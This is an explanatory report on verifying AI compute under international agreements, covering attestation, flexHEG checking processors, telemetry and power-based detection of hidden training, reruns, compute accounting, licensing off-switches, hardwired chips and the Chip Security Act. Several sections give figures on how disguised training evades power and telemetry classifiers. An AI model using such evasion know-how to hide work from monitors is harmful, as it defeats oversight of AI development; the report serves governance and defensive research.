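The small piece of code that makes the first check is called the root of trust, and everyone has to accept it without further proof. Each program that passes then checks the next one before handing control to it, so the chain of checks can extend from the firmware to the operating system and beyond.

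This keeps unapproved firmware off the chip, but an outsider still has no evidence that the check took place. Attestation provides that evidence. As each program loads, the chip computes and stores a hash of it, a short string of digits that would almost certainly differ if even one bit of the program had changed. To get a report, the inspector sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the stored hashes and the random number with its private key, and the inspector compares the hashes with those of approved software. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.

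Secure boot needs no secrets on the chip, since the public key only has to be safe from overwriting. Attestation relies on a private key that must stay secret, because anyone who extracted it from the chip could sign false reports.

Confidential computing also protects the data. Suppose a regulator has a secret safety test and a company has a secret model. They both study a program and agree to use it, then encrypt their data so that only that program, on particular hardware, can read it. The hardware runs the program without letting either party see the other's data, then signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) noted that in April 2025 the technology did not yet cover jobs spread over several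 GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

All of these methods depend on the chip's maker. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for checking the outputs of commercial AI services, argues that attestation moves trust to the vendor's keys and firmware, and to the chip's ability to avoid leaking secrets through physical effects such as power use. Vendors make mistakes, as Nvidia did when it signed and released a driver without the complete mining limiter. A government may also distrust a vendor from a rival country.

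Security features of this kind have a mixed record so far. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's features during 2024. Manufacturers can often patch firmware but not circuits, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

### What a matching hash leaves open

An inspector who knows which firmware a chip loaded still does not know which kernels its users ran. Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates to provide this information. Before each job, the operator would declare whether it was training or inference, and which parts of memory would hold the model, the training data and the users' queries. System software protected by secure boot would compare the declaration with the code and with how data moved during the job. During training, for example, data moves between chips regularly as they pool the changes they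 have computed for the model. The chip would then sign a certificate linking the trained model to the code and data that produced it.

An operator might hand over only the convenient certificates, so the chip could also keep a secure count of every certificate. If the count is 500 and the inspector has 499, the certificate for one job is missing.

Comparing the declaration with the code is the hard part. A matching hash shows that a program is identical to one the inspector already has, which helps only if someone has worked out what that program does. Developers revise their programs constantly, and every revision has a new hash. Even an unchanged training program could train a translation model one week and a prohibited model the next, because it takes its data as input. The inspector could ask for hashes of the data too, but would then need to know what was in the data.

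No method can work out what every possible program does, as Rice proved, but inspectors could insist on code that is easier to analyse. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing training code into standard parts, one to measure the model's error, one to calculate how to change the model, and one to apply the change. An inspector could then swap in a trusted version of the calculation and check whether the results agreed. But the general task of identifying the code, model and data when an operator has tried to obscure them is still on their list of open problems.

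### Logs, scans and declarations

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a way to learn about a workload while relying less on the accelerator's own security. A separate trusted processor, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG, would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with the accelerator. Ideally, all data and instructions would pass through this processor before reaching the accelerator. Authorised parties could update the rules it checks.

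The simplest use of such a processor is to keep logs for a later audit. At random moments, it would take a snapshot of the accelerator's memory and store its hash. At the audit, the developer would have to produce full snapshots that matched the hashes, along with the code and data that led from each snapshot to the next.

Reading the logs would reveal almost everything about the work, including trade secrets. It would also take skilled engineers a lot of time, especially if someone had designed the workload to hide a violation. To protect secrets, developers could keep the logs on site, and regulators would open them only after an incident, as investigators do with an aircraft's flight recorder.

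Automated scanning requires less of developers, who would not have to change their programs or show them to an auditor. The trusted processor would classify each job from general signs such as power use, memory use, the number of chips and the pattern of communication between them. Petrie and Aarne expect errors in both directions. A company that sets off a false alarm may not want to reveal its workload to disprove it, and a determined operator could keep adjusting a prohibited workload until it passed. They suggest periodically updating the classifier and rerunning it on old logs, so that an operator could never be sure that a past deception would stay hidden.

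Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this kind of classification in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using nine GPU models that ranged from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. During 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, they recorded nine of the GPUs' built-in readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

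They also disguised training in 20 ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other 19. It caught at least 90% of the training in 15 of the 20 cases, but its accuracy on the hardest workloads was between 43% and 87%.

Collecting built-in readings adds almost no overhead. An earlier system, WAVE, recognised types of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy, but the profiler it used made programs take 13 to 54 times as long, according to the overheads Rahman and Tajdari cite.

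The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training runs as training. At that rate, if 9,900 GPUs were doing inference and 100 were secretly training, an inspector would get about 300 false alarms and 99 real ones. The inspector could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training.

The results also assume that nobody has tampered with the readings, but an operator who controls the software might alter them. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, explored signals for inspectors who trust neither the chip nor its host computer. These include changes in how long test calculations take, which indicate how busy the chip is.

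Petrie and Aarne's most ambitious option is compute graph declaration. A compute graph lists all of a job's operations and the data passed between them. The developer would declare each operation, such as multiplying two matrices or sending a block of data to another chip, before or during the job. The trusted processor would recompute a random part of each result and use cryptography to check the transfers. It could then confirm a claim about the whole job without revealing the details to the inspector.

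Declaring every operation in advance does not suit programs that choose their next step from the data, as mixture-of-experts models do when they send different words to different parts of the network. A list made during the job avoids this problem because it contains only the operations the chip performed. An inspector can use it to work out how much computation the program required, whichever branches it took. The GeForce 3's driver could work this out before running a program because the program had no branches.

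Petrie and Aarne estimate that one accelerator would add about 10 kilobytes a second to the list, which is easy to store, but 100,000 accelerators would add a gigabyte a second. The trusted processors would have to share the work of analysing this data and time their checks carefully, since a mistimed check could leave a gap. Petrie and Aarne think the method needs significant research before anyone can use it.

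Some rules can be checked with only a summary of what the accelerators ran. To count the operations that went into a model, each trusted processor could keep a separate total for every accelerator whose data had reached it. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, getting 5,000 because its own operations were counted twice. With separate totals, A's log has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct 3,000. The log for a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes.

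### Running part of the job again

An inspector can also check declared work by rerunning parts of it on other computers. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The inspector could pick random pairs of consecutive checkpoints, run the declared code on the declared data from the earlier one in each pair, and see whether the result matched the later one. For inference, the inspector would rerun a sample of users' queries.

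Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints and the operator has lied about 50 of them. An inspector who reruns 60 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false segment. If the operator has lied about only one, the chance is 6%. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend tests that take less computation, which an inspector can apply to every segment.

The reruns would run on a trusted cluster. The inspector would supply and secure the computers, and the operator would control what information left the site, which might be only a "pass" or "fail".

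This method works however many instructions the chip has, because the inspector only needs to check whether one declared program turns the declared inputs into the declared result, without listing everything the chip could run. The other external methods don't need such a list either, since they compare a declaration with the chip's traffic, its power use or the total work it could have done. A chip can therefore be inspected and still be fully programmable.

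A successful rerun shows that the declared code can produce the result, but the operator might have produced it another way. Baker and colleagues would make this harder by requiring a verifiably random starting model and a random order for the training data. Inspectors could also test whether each checkpoint shows signs of having memorized its most recent training data, as a genuine one should. But the order can't be random when a model generates its own training data as it learns, and Baker and colleagues accept that someone may find new ways around these tests.

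Even an honest rerun may not match exactly, because computers round their results and the order of the steps affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000, get 1,004 and round it to 1,000. Adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If the machine added the two 4s first and then added the 8 to 1,000, it would get 1,008 and round it to 1,010. *Hawkeye* (2026) traces much of the problem to Nvidia's matrix circuits, whose rounding rules and order of addition are not fully public.

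One solution is to measure how far results differ. *DiFR* (2025) compares a model's output with the predictions of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. This method can detect 4-bit quantization, which saves money by storing the model's numbers less precisely. Given 300 tokens (words or parts of words) from the original model and 300 from a quantized one, it would pick out the quantized one more than 99.9% of the time.

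Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that inspectors can instead reproduce inference bit for bit if the operator records the right information and the software avoids certain operations. They do not need the same model of GPU as the operator, because software can imitate the rounding of several Nvidia chips. The rounding errors are evidence of which hardware and software the operator used. Requiring an exact match also makes it harder for a dishonest operator to hide extra work among small differences.

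Both methods require access to the model, which an ordinary customer of a closed AI service does not have. A zero-knowledge proof would let the service prove how it computed an answer without revealing the model. But according to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient such system takes about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary eight-GPU deployment takes to read the prompt. The proof also covers a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, not the model that customers use.

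### Sampling the traffic between chips

Chips running large AI workloads must constantly exchange data. A network tap copies a random sample of this traffic, including kernels on their way to the accelerators. Baker and colleagues would rerun some of these kernels on trusted chips, then check that the traffic as a whole was consistent only with the declared program. They describe this last step as an unsolved problem.

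The best but most difficult place for a tap is between individual AI chips. They exchange terabytes a second over proprietary links, so manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware to fit taps there. Connections between servers are slower and more standardised, but a tap there would miss everything that happens inside a server. Even between servers, traffic of 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the operator would also have to share the keys.

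### Measuring the power supply

Power sensors are simpler devices, and inspectors could fit them to existing data centres. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models left out of its training data. Training stood out mainly because it includes a step that updates the model, which inference does not.

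The pair then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four kinds of disguise. They tested each kind with a classifier trained on other disguises but not on that one. It detected three of the kinds at least 99% of the time and the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, though an extra rule raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, detected hidden training without needing examples of it. Kimpson recorded the supply current of an H200 doing only its declared work, which was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, and fitted a model that flagged anything different. On the test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training, lasting between five seconds and four minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete bursts, with a median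 delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Like fixed-function hardware, this approach has a closed list of permitted activities, but the list is set in the agreement rather than in the circuits. The operator has to declare every workload, and anything else counts as an anomaly. An alarm therefore indicates undeclared work, which may or may not be training. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm almost constantly while the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

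The monitor depends on complete and accurate recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left out the idle recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which would be hard for an inspector to miss. Corrupted recordings are more dangerous because, if they include training, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any false alarms. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and later test the monitor with work they know to be training. Kimpson tested one GPU and a small model, and a commercial service with many models and changing demand would have far more work to declare.

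A single meter for a whole data centre would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether training could be detected from a data centre's total power use, using simulated data. In large training runs, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls rhythmically. A method that tracked this rhythm as it drifted detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows without training.

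The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of the windows, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. The method has not been tested on power data from a real data centre, and other machines whose power use has a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms.

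### Adding up the operations

An inspector who has confirmed the declared work can compare it with everything the chips could have done, a method called compute accounting. A cluster of a thousand H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, performs about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days at 40% of peak.

The inspector can count the chips and the days accurately but has to estimate the utilisation, assumed here to be 40%. The margin of error depends on that estimate, since the total would be 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations at 35% and 1.2 × 10²⁴ at 45%. If the declared work accounts for 40% and the inspector cannot rule out 45%, 1.3 × 10²³ operations could be undeclared. That is thirteen times the size at which a training run would need approval under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose.

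Real uncertainty can be much larger, since utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that operators use their expensive chips efficiently. The inspector can then work out how much chip time the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × achievable utilisation)

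The cluster in the example ran for 720,000 chip-hours. If the inspector thinks 45% utilisation was achievable, the declared work accounts for 640,000 of them and leaves 80,000 unexplained. The operator could have used those hours for hidden work, or its software could be inefficient.

Another option is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used. But the energy per operation varies with the format and values of the numbers, where the chip stores them, and the chip's voltage. If 300 watts remain after subtracting overheads, the chips could be doing 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at one trillionth of a joule each, or twice as many at half the energy each.

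In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured how much hidden work a power meter could miss on Nvidia A100 chips. They assumed a perfect meter and an operator who had done the declared work. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because they calculated capacity for the declared number format, and the chips work faster in some other formats.

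That is a theoretical upper limit, but they also showed that an operator could hide at least 0.41 of capacity. The upper limit fell to 0.059 when they let the inspector rerun the declared work under matching conditions and placed the tightest restrictions on the operator.

At full speed, the cluster in the example could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. If the A100 results applied to it, 41% of capacity would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for a training run that Scher and colleagues would prohibit. Even 5.9% would be 1.5 × 10²³ operations, enough for a run that would require approval. Power readings are therefore weak evidence of how much work the cluster did unless the inspector can also rerun some of it.

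Baker and colleagues think external checks suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. That share becomes harder to tolerate as clusters grow and developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. Compute accounting covers only the chips that inspectors know about, so inspectors would need other ways to find hidden data centres, such as tracking chips from the factory onwards.

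### Asking the people involved

Baker and colleagues suggested a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, known ways to cheat among them, but they do not expect on-chip or off-chip checks to be reliable until researchers have developed those answers. The 2026 experiments are a start, but the power tests covered single chips or simulated data, and most of the disguises were not adapted to the detector.

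Evidence from people requires less new technology. Whistleblower programmes could offer employees rewards, anonymity and regular private meetings with inspectors. Inspectors could interview staff and check their accounts for inconsistencies. National intelligence agencies could search for violations without the operator's cooperation.

These methods work best when many people know what is going on. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with contributing to GPT-4, its 2023 model. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With a team of 30, it would be 26%. A government could also choose people who were unlikely to report one. Teams may shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering, although Baker and colleagues expect some people will still have to run the organisations and build and maintain the data centres.

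## Could accelerators be restricted to a narrower set of operations?

An agreement could also limit in advance what accelerators do, leaving inspectors less to check afterwards. Most published proposals would limit how many chips can work together, or for how long, but let each chip run any kernel. Framework-based verification comes closest to fixed-function hardware, because it would restrict developers to a closed list of operations.

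| Proposal | What it would restrict | Could developers run any kernel? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework-based verification | The functions through which developers use the chip | No |
| Fixed set | Which chips can exchange data at high speed | Yes |
| Offline licensing | How long a chip runs at full speed | Yes, while the licence lasts |
| Embedded off-switches | How many operations a chip performs on one licence | Yes, while the licence lasts |
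| FlexHEG | Whatever its current rules cover | Depends on the rules |

### A short list of functions

AI developers mostly work through software frameworks such as PyTorch, which supply ready-made functions and also accept kernels that developers write themselves. Petrie and Aarne describe a stricter framework that would offer a limited set of functions and would be the only way to use the accelerator.

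Such a framework could leave out some functions. For example, it could require developers to list all of a job's operations in advance, which would rule out loops whose length depends on the data. Inspectors could then calculate how much computation a job would need before it started, as with the GeForce 3's vertex programs.

The framework could also require information that makes a rule easy to check. Suppose developers had to enter a model's dimensions in order to create it. For a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, two rules of thumb are

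parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has about 6.4 billion parameters. Training it on a trillion tokens takes about 3.9 × 10²² operations, enough to need approval under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. The framework could block the job from starting without that approval.

Petrie and Aarne expect this approach to be more robust than guessing the type of workload from power or memory use. If developers cannot write a prohibited job, no classifier has to recognise one, and there are no false alarms. But developers would have to adapt their work to the framework, which would ideally run on several manufacturers' chips. Adapting PyTorch might be easier than building a new framework, but it was not designed as a security barrier and could contain vulnerabilities.

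This list would be part of the software, unlike the one on an old graphics card, so the accelerator itself could still run anything. Something else would have to stop developers from sending it kernels directly. Petrie and Aarne make the related point that attestation can show what software a developer used but cannot prevent the developer from using different software.

The list of permitted operations would also be hard to choose. Silicon Graphics' compiler built general shading programs out of blending and table lookups, so designers would have to consider what a framework's functions can do in combination. Even a framework meant only for inference would have to include matrix multiplication, which training also needs. Petrie and Aarne do not propose a specific list.

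### Limiting which chips can work together

Training a large model requires many chips that exchange data quickly. In a 2024 working paper for RAND, a US research organisation, Kulp and colleagues proposed a mechanism called fixed set, which would limit how many chips could exchange data at that speed. As Ansari describes it, each chip would communicate at high speed only with a set number of preauthorised chips, called a pod, and much more slowly with chips outside the pod. Ansari also mentions a proposal from the US Bureau of Industry and Security to limit communication outside the pod to 1 gigabyte a second.

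As a simplified example, suppose a chip has to send 200 gigabytes of updates at each step of training, which is two bytes for each parameter of a 100-billion-parameter model. This takes about 0.2 seconds at 900 gigabytes a second, the speed of the direct links between H100s, but more than three minutes if the chip is limited to 1 gigabyte a second. A chatbot's answer is only a few kilobytes of text, so users wouldn't notice the limit.

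The fixed-set proposal would restrict the connections between chips, not the kernels that run on them. It also works only if training continues to need fast connections. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and rates chip-level limits on networking as speculative. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) reports that training across separate data centres has matured rapidly since 2023, and presents this as an opportunity for Europe, which has trouble finding enough power at any one site. The same progress makes the fixed-set proposal less useful. According to Ansari, nobody has published a calculation of which speed limit would prevent the largest training runs while still permitting legitimate scientific computing.

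Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* attempts a calculation of this kind for AI data centres. Its design would use ordinary network equipment instead of new chips:

1. The operator groups accelerators into pods that are just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. For a model of 6 trillion parameters, a pod might have 72 GPUs and 13.5 terabytes of fast memory.
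2. A device at the edge of each pod limits its outside traffic to 1 gigabit, or 125 megabytes, a second. The heaviest legitimate mix of queries would need an estimated 30 to 60.
3. A router sends each user's request to a randomly chosen pod, which makes it hard for pods to cooperate on a training run.
4. Cameras, enclosures and inspections protect the equipment.

Lucid Computing estimates that secretly training a model ten times as large in these pods would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as usual, partly because the training data structures would fill about 480 terabytes, the memory of 36 pods. The estimate comes from an analysis by an AI research tool and depends directly on the traffic limit. With a limit of 10 gigabits a second, the factor would be 35. The company says that its guarantees are weaker for smaller models and for entirely new training methods, and that it has not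 yet built the system or had anyone try to defeat it.

This design would also narrow what developers could do with the chips. Each pod would accept only requests for inference, so a program outside the pod would have to run any web searches or code that a model needed. Lucid Computing expects little difficulty with text generation or classification, but much more disruption for researchers who debug interactively, fine-tune models or write their own kernels.

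### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, another mechanism in Kulp and colleagues' paper, a GPU would need a valid licence to run at full speed. When the licence expired, the GPU would drop to 1% of its normal performance, so a month-long job would take more than eight years. The licence is a signed file that could reach the chip by any route, including on a storage device, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

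Chips with similar features are already on sale. Ansari compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, which Intel uses to control access to some features of its processors. The US think tank CNAS (2024) noted that some commercial products already use hardware operating licences, which it compared to the product keys that unlock software.

A licence alone does not reveal what a chip has been doing, but a regulator could make each renewal depend on evidence from the previous period, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. An operator who failed to show that past work followed the rules would then lose the use of the chips.

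A licence check in one place on the chip might not withstand a sophisticated physical attack. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposed spreading thousands of small, independent circuits across the chip. Each of these security blocks would work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the authorising body.
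3. If that body approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, then increases its allowance.
5. Each operation that passes through the block reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops working.

Every block would perform a small task, such as addition or directing data around the chip, and the chip's results would be wrong if any block stopped. An attacker would therefore have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

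The chips would stop working unless someone renewed their licences, because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room. Their users would therefore depend on the authorising body. Petrie notes that destroying all the keys for signing licences would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping backups of the keys in several places. Licences would also have to last for days so that chips could keep working through a network failure.

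A security block would treat a climate simulation and a prohibited training run alike, so the body that issues the licences would have to distinguish between them. Petrie leaves the question of how that body would decide outside the paper's scope. Ansari sees the main objection to remote disablement as political, since many states would not accept a system that let someone else switch off their chips.

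### A checking processor with changeable rules

The flexHEG design combines a programmable accelerator with a second programmable processor that checks it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) set out the idea, and *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) added that the mechanism should be open source and resist tampering, even by states.

Petrie and Aarne give the checking processor general-purpose logic so that it can enforce many kinds of rule, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It could limit the size of a cluster, much as a fixed set would, by controlling which chips can decrypt each other's data. It could also require licences, or count the operations that went into a model and stop the accelerator at a limit.

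A processor that checks an accelerator by recomputing some of its work could be much slower than the accelerator. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 192 main computing units, and Petrie and Aarne suggest a processor that could recompute the work of one of them. It would also be simpler than the accelerator and contain fewer trade secrets, so its designers could publish the plans and let outsiders compare them with scans of randomly selected chips.

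In Petrie and Aarne's preferred design, the processor could block any data or instructions on their way into the accelerator, and nobody would have to trust the accelerator's internal workings. If this were built into new chips, they estimate it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work until the new chips displace the old ones in frontier AI development. A quicker option would be to replace the card that connects accelerators to the data centre's network, which they think could take two to four years if it proved straightforward.

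An enclosure that shows signs of tampering may be enough for verification, because inspectors can respond later. To enforce rules on future use, the enclosure would have to permanently disable the accelerator, for example with a surge of voltage, before an intruder could disable the checks. It would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

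### Who may change the rules?

A fixed-function chip's list of operations doesn't change after it leaves the factory. If the rules on an accelerator can change, whoever controls the changes could weaken the rules or use them to restrict a rival.

Petrie and Aarne would require signatures from at least *k* of *n* parties for each update. If four of five governments had to agree, no government could change the rules alone, and any two could block a change. A higher *k* gives more protection against abuse but makes it harder to fix a bad rule. If all five had to sign, any one could block every update, including an urgent security fix.

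Updates would also need enforcement, since an operator could decline to install a stricter rule. Each licence could specify the oldest permitted version of the rules. If licences lasted three months, an operator could delay a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but create more work for operators.

One way to limit abuse is to make some of the rules permanent. For example, the chip could have a slower basic mode that no later update could remove. Its owner could then always use the chip in that mode, even if the other parties turned hostile. But if someone found a security flaw in the mode, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

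The parties would also have to trust the processor's design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could each supply a checking processor for every device, and the device would lock down if the two processors disagreed. This might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. But they advise against letting one bloc supply the only checking processor for another bloc's chips, because the supplier could plant flaws in the licence system and use them to restrict its rival.

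RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres that give up much of their flexibility to protect AI models from the most capable states. Engineers would include only the features each centre needs, and would use formal methods to check mathematically that the most sensitive parts meet their specifications. The software would be fixed, and outside connections would be limited. RAND says these constraints limit how widely the design can be used, and recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The centres are meant to prevent theft and sabotage rather than to verify an agreement, but a small, fixed system would presumably also be easier for an inspector to check.

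### Chips for one kind of model

A few companies have returned to something like fixed-function hardware to make AI faster and cheaper. They have gone to different lengths.

| Chip | What it can run | What users can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Any kernel that fits the hardware | The whole program |
| Etched Sohu | Transformers | The choice of transformer |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | The length of input it handles, and small add-ons to the model |

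In 2024 Etched announced Sohu, a chip with the transformer design built in. The company said the chip could not run most traditional AI models, including AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, and the systems that choose Instagram's adverts. In return, Etched said, a Sohu system could produce over 500,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. Analytics India Magazine's *Etched Takes a Risky Bet on Transformers to Topple NVIDIA* quotes Etched's chief executive, Gavin Uberti, calling transformers "this one very narrow class of model".

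Transformers are a narrow class of model for a chip designer, but the class is still broad for an inspector because it includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and would include most of the models that an agreement might prohibit. Limiting a chip to transformers would exclude protein prediction but not separate a permitted chatbot from a forbidden one. The limit also would not by itself separate training from inference, because developers use the same transformer in both.

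Taalas went much further and built a single model into the circuits. According to Taalas, its HC1 chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, at more than 17,000 tokens a second per user. The HC1 holds the model's parameters in its transistors, whereas a GPU has to keep fetching them from memory. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reported Taalas's claim that this made the chip 73 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, using a tenth of the power.

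The HC1 is not completely fixed. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) quotes the company as saying that users can change the context window, which is the amount of text the model takes into account, and fine-tune the model with low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves the original parameters alone and adds a correction. Where the model would multiply an input x by a matrix W, it now computes

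Wx + B(Ax)

where A and B are much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 has a 16 × 4,096 matrix A and a 4,096 × 16 matrix B, with 131,072 numbers between them, or 0.8% as many. In the HC1, W is in the circuits, while the adapter is in ordinary on-chip memory.

### What a hardwired chip would offer an inspector

None of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's survey is a chip built for one model, and no published work seems to propose such chips for verification. Their makers promote them for speed and cost. But they would let an inspector answer some questions unusually well.

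An inspector who knew that a chip was an HC1 would know which model it ran, and that its owner could not use it to train a different one. The chip's work would not count towards a limit on training operations, so the inspector could concentrate on the programmable chips. A regulator could also test the model before the chip went into production, and the results would apply to every chip that ran it without an adapter. Even a small adapter can change a model's behaviour, so the operator would have to declare adapters for testing too.

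The inspector would still have to confirm that the chip contained the declared model. According to CBINEWS, only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ from one model to the next, so chips for different models might look the same from outside. The inspector could run test prompts on the chip and compare its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The copy would have to reproduce the chip's arithmetic, because coarse rounding can change a model's answers. The HC1 uses a proprietary 3-bit format, which allows only eight values, along with 6-bit parameters, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Even a perfect match would not show what users were asking the model to do.

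No one can change the rules built into a hardwired chip, which prevents tampering but also prevents necessary updates. If regulators discovered that a built-in model was dangerous, they could not update its parameters. They could require an adapter that corrected the problem, if one existed, or withdraw the chips.

The commercial drawback is similar. Llama 3.1 came out in mid-2024 and was already old by AI standards when the HC1 appeared in early 2026. Taalas says it can shorten this delay, and *Taalas HC1*, from the newsletter kaitchup, puts the time from receiving a new model to having working cards at about two months. If a developer released a new model every three months, its hardwired chips would run the latest one for only one month in three.

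Large models would also need many chips. Taalas's second chip, the HC2, is for models of about 20 billion parameters. At 20 billion parameters per chip, one copy of a 6-trillion-parameter model, the size in Lucid Computing's example, would need about 300 chips, and a new version of the model would need another 300. Taalas has simulated a group of chips running a 671-billion-parameter model, according to kaitchup, but the HC1 it has demonstrated runs a far smaller one.

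In August 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas, which hardwires AI models into chips (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026). AMD plans to use these chips alongside its programmable GPUs, so an inspector at a data centre using both would still have to check the GPUs. A month earlier, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had said that GPUs would keep most of the AI chip market because they can support new models (Kwon, *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*, 2026).

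## What do chipmakers and lawmakers accept today?

By the end of 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring checks on where AI chips are after their sale, but not on what code they run. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, aims to stop people from smuggling advanced chips into China in breach of US export controls.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The range is wide because much smuggling goes undetected, and indictments and press investigations account for only about 300,000. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. He told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing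 Nvidia's chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips in foreign countries. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text, under which the mechanism must help show whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip. Commerce would decide which mechanisms to require. The main options are:

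| Option | Evidence it would provide | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | An auditor sees the chips at the approved site | Takes staff and travel |
| Company certification | A US-based company states that it has kept secure control of the chips | Relies on the company's word |
| Location signal | A chip's replies show roughly where it is | Needs a network connection |

Some news reports call the second option "attestation", but it is a statement made by a company. In the attestation used for verification, a chip signs a report on its own software.

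Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits because an operator who knows the date can prepare.

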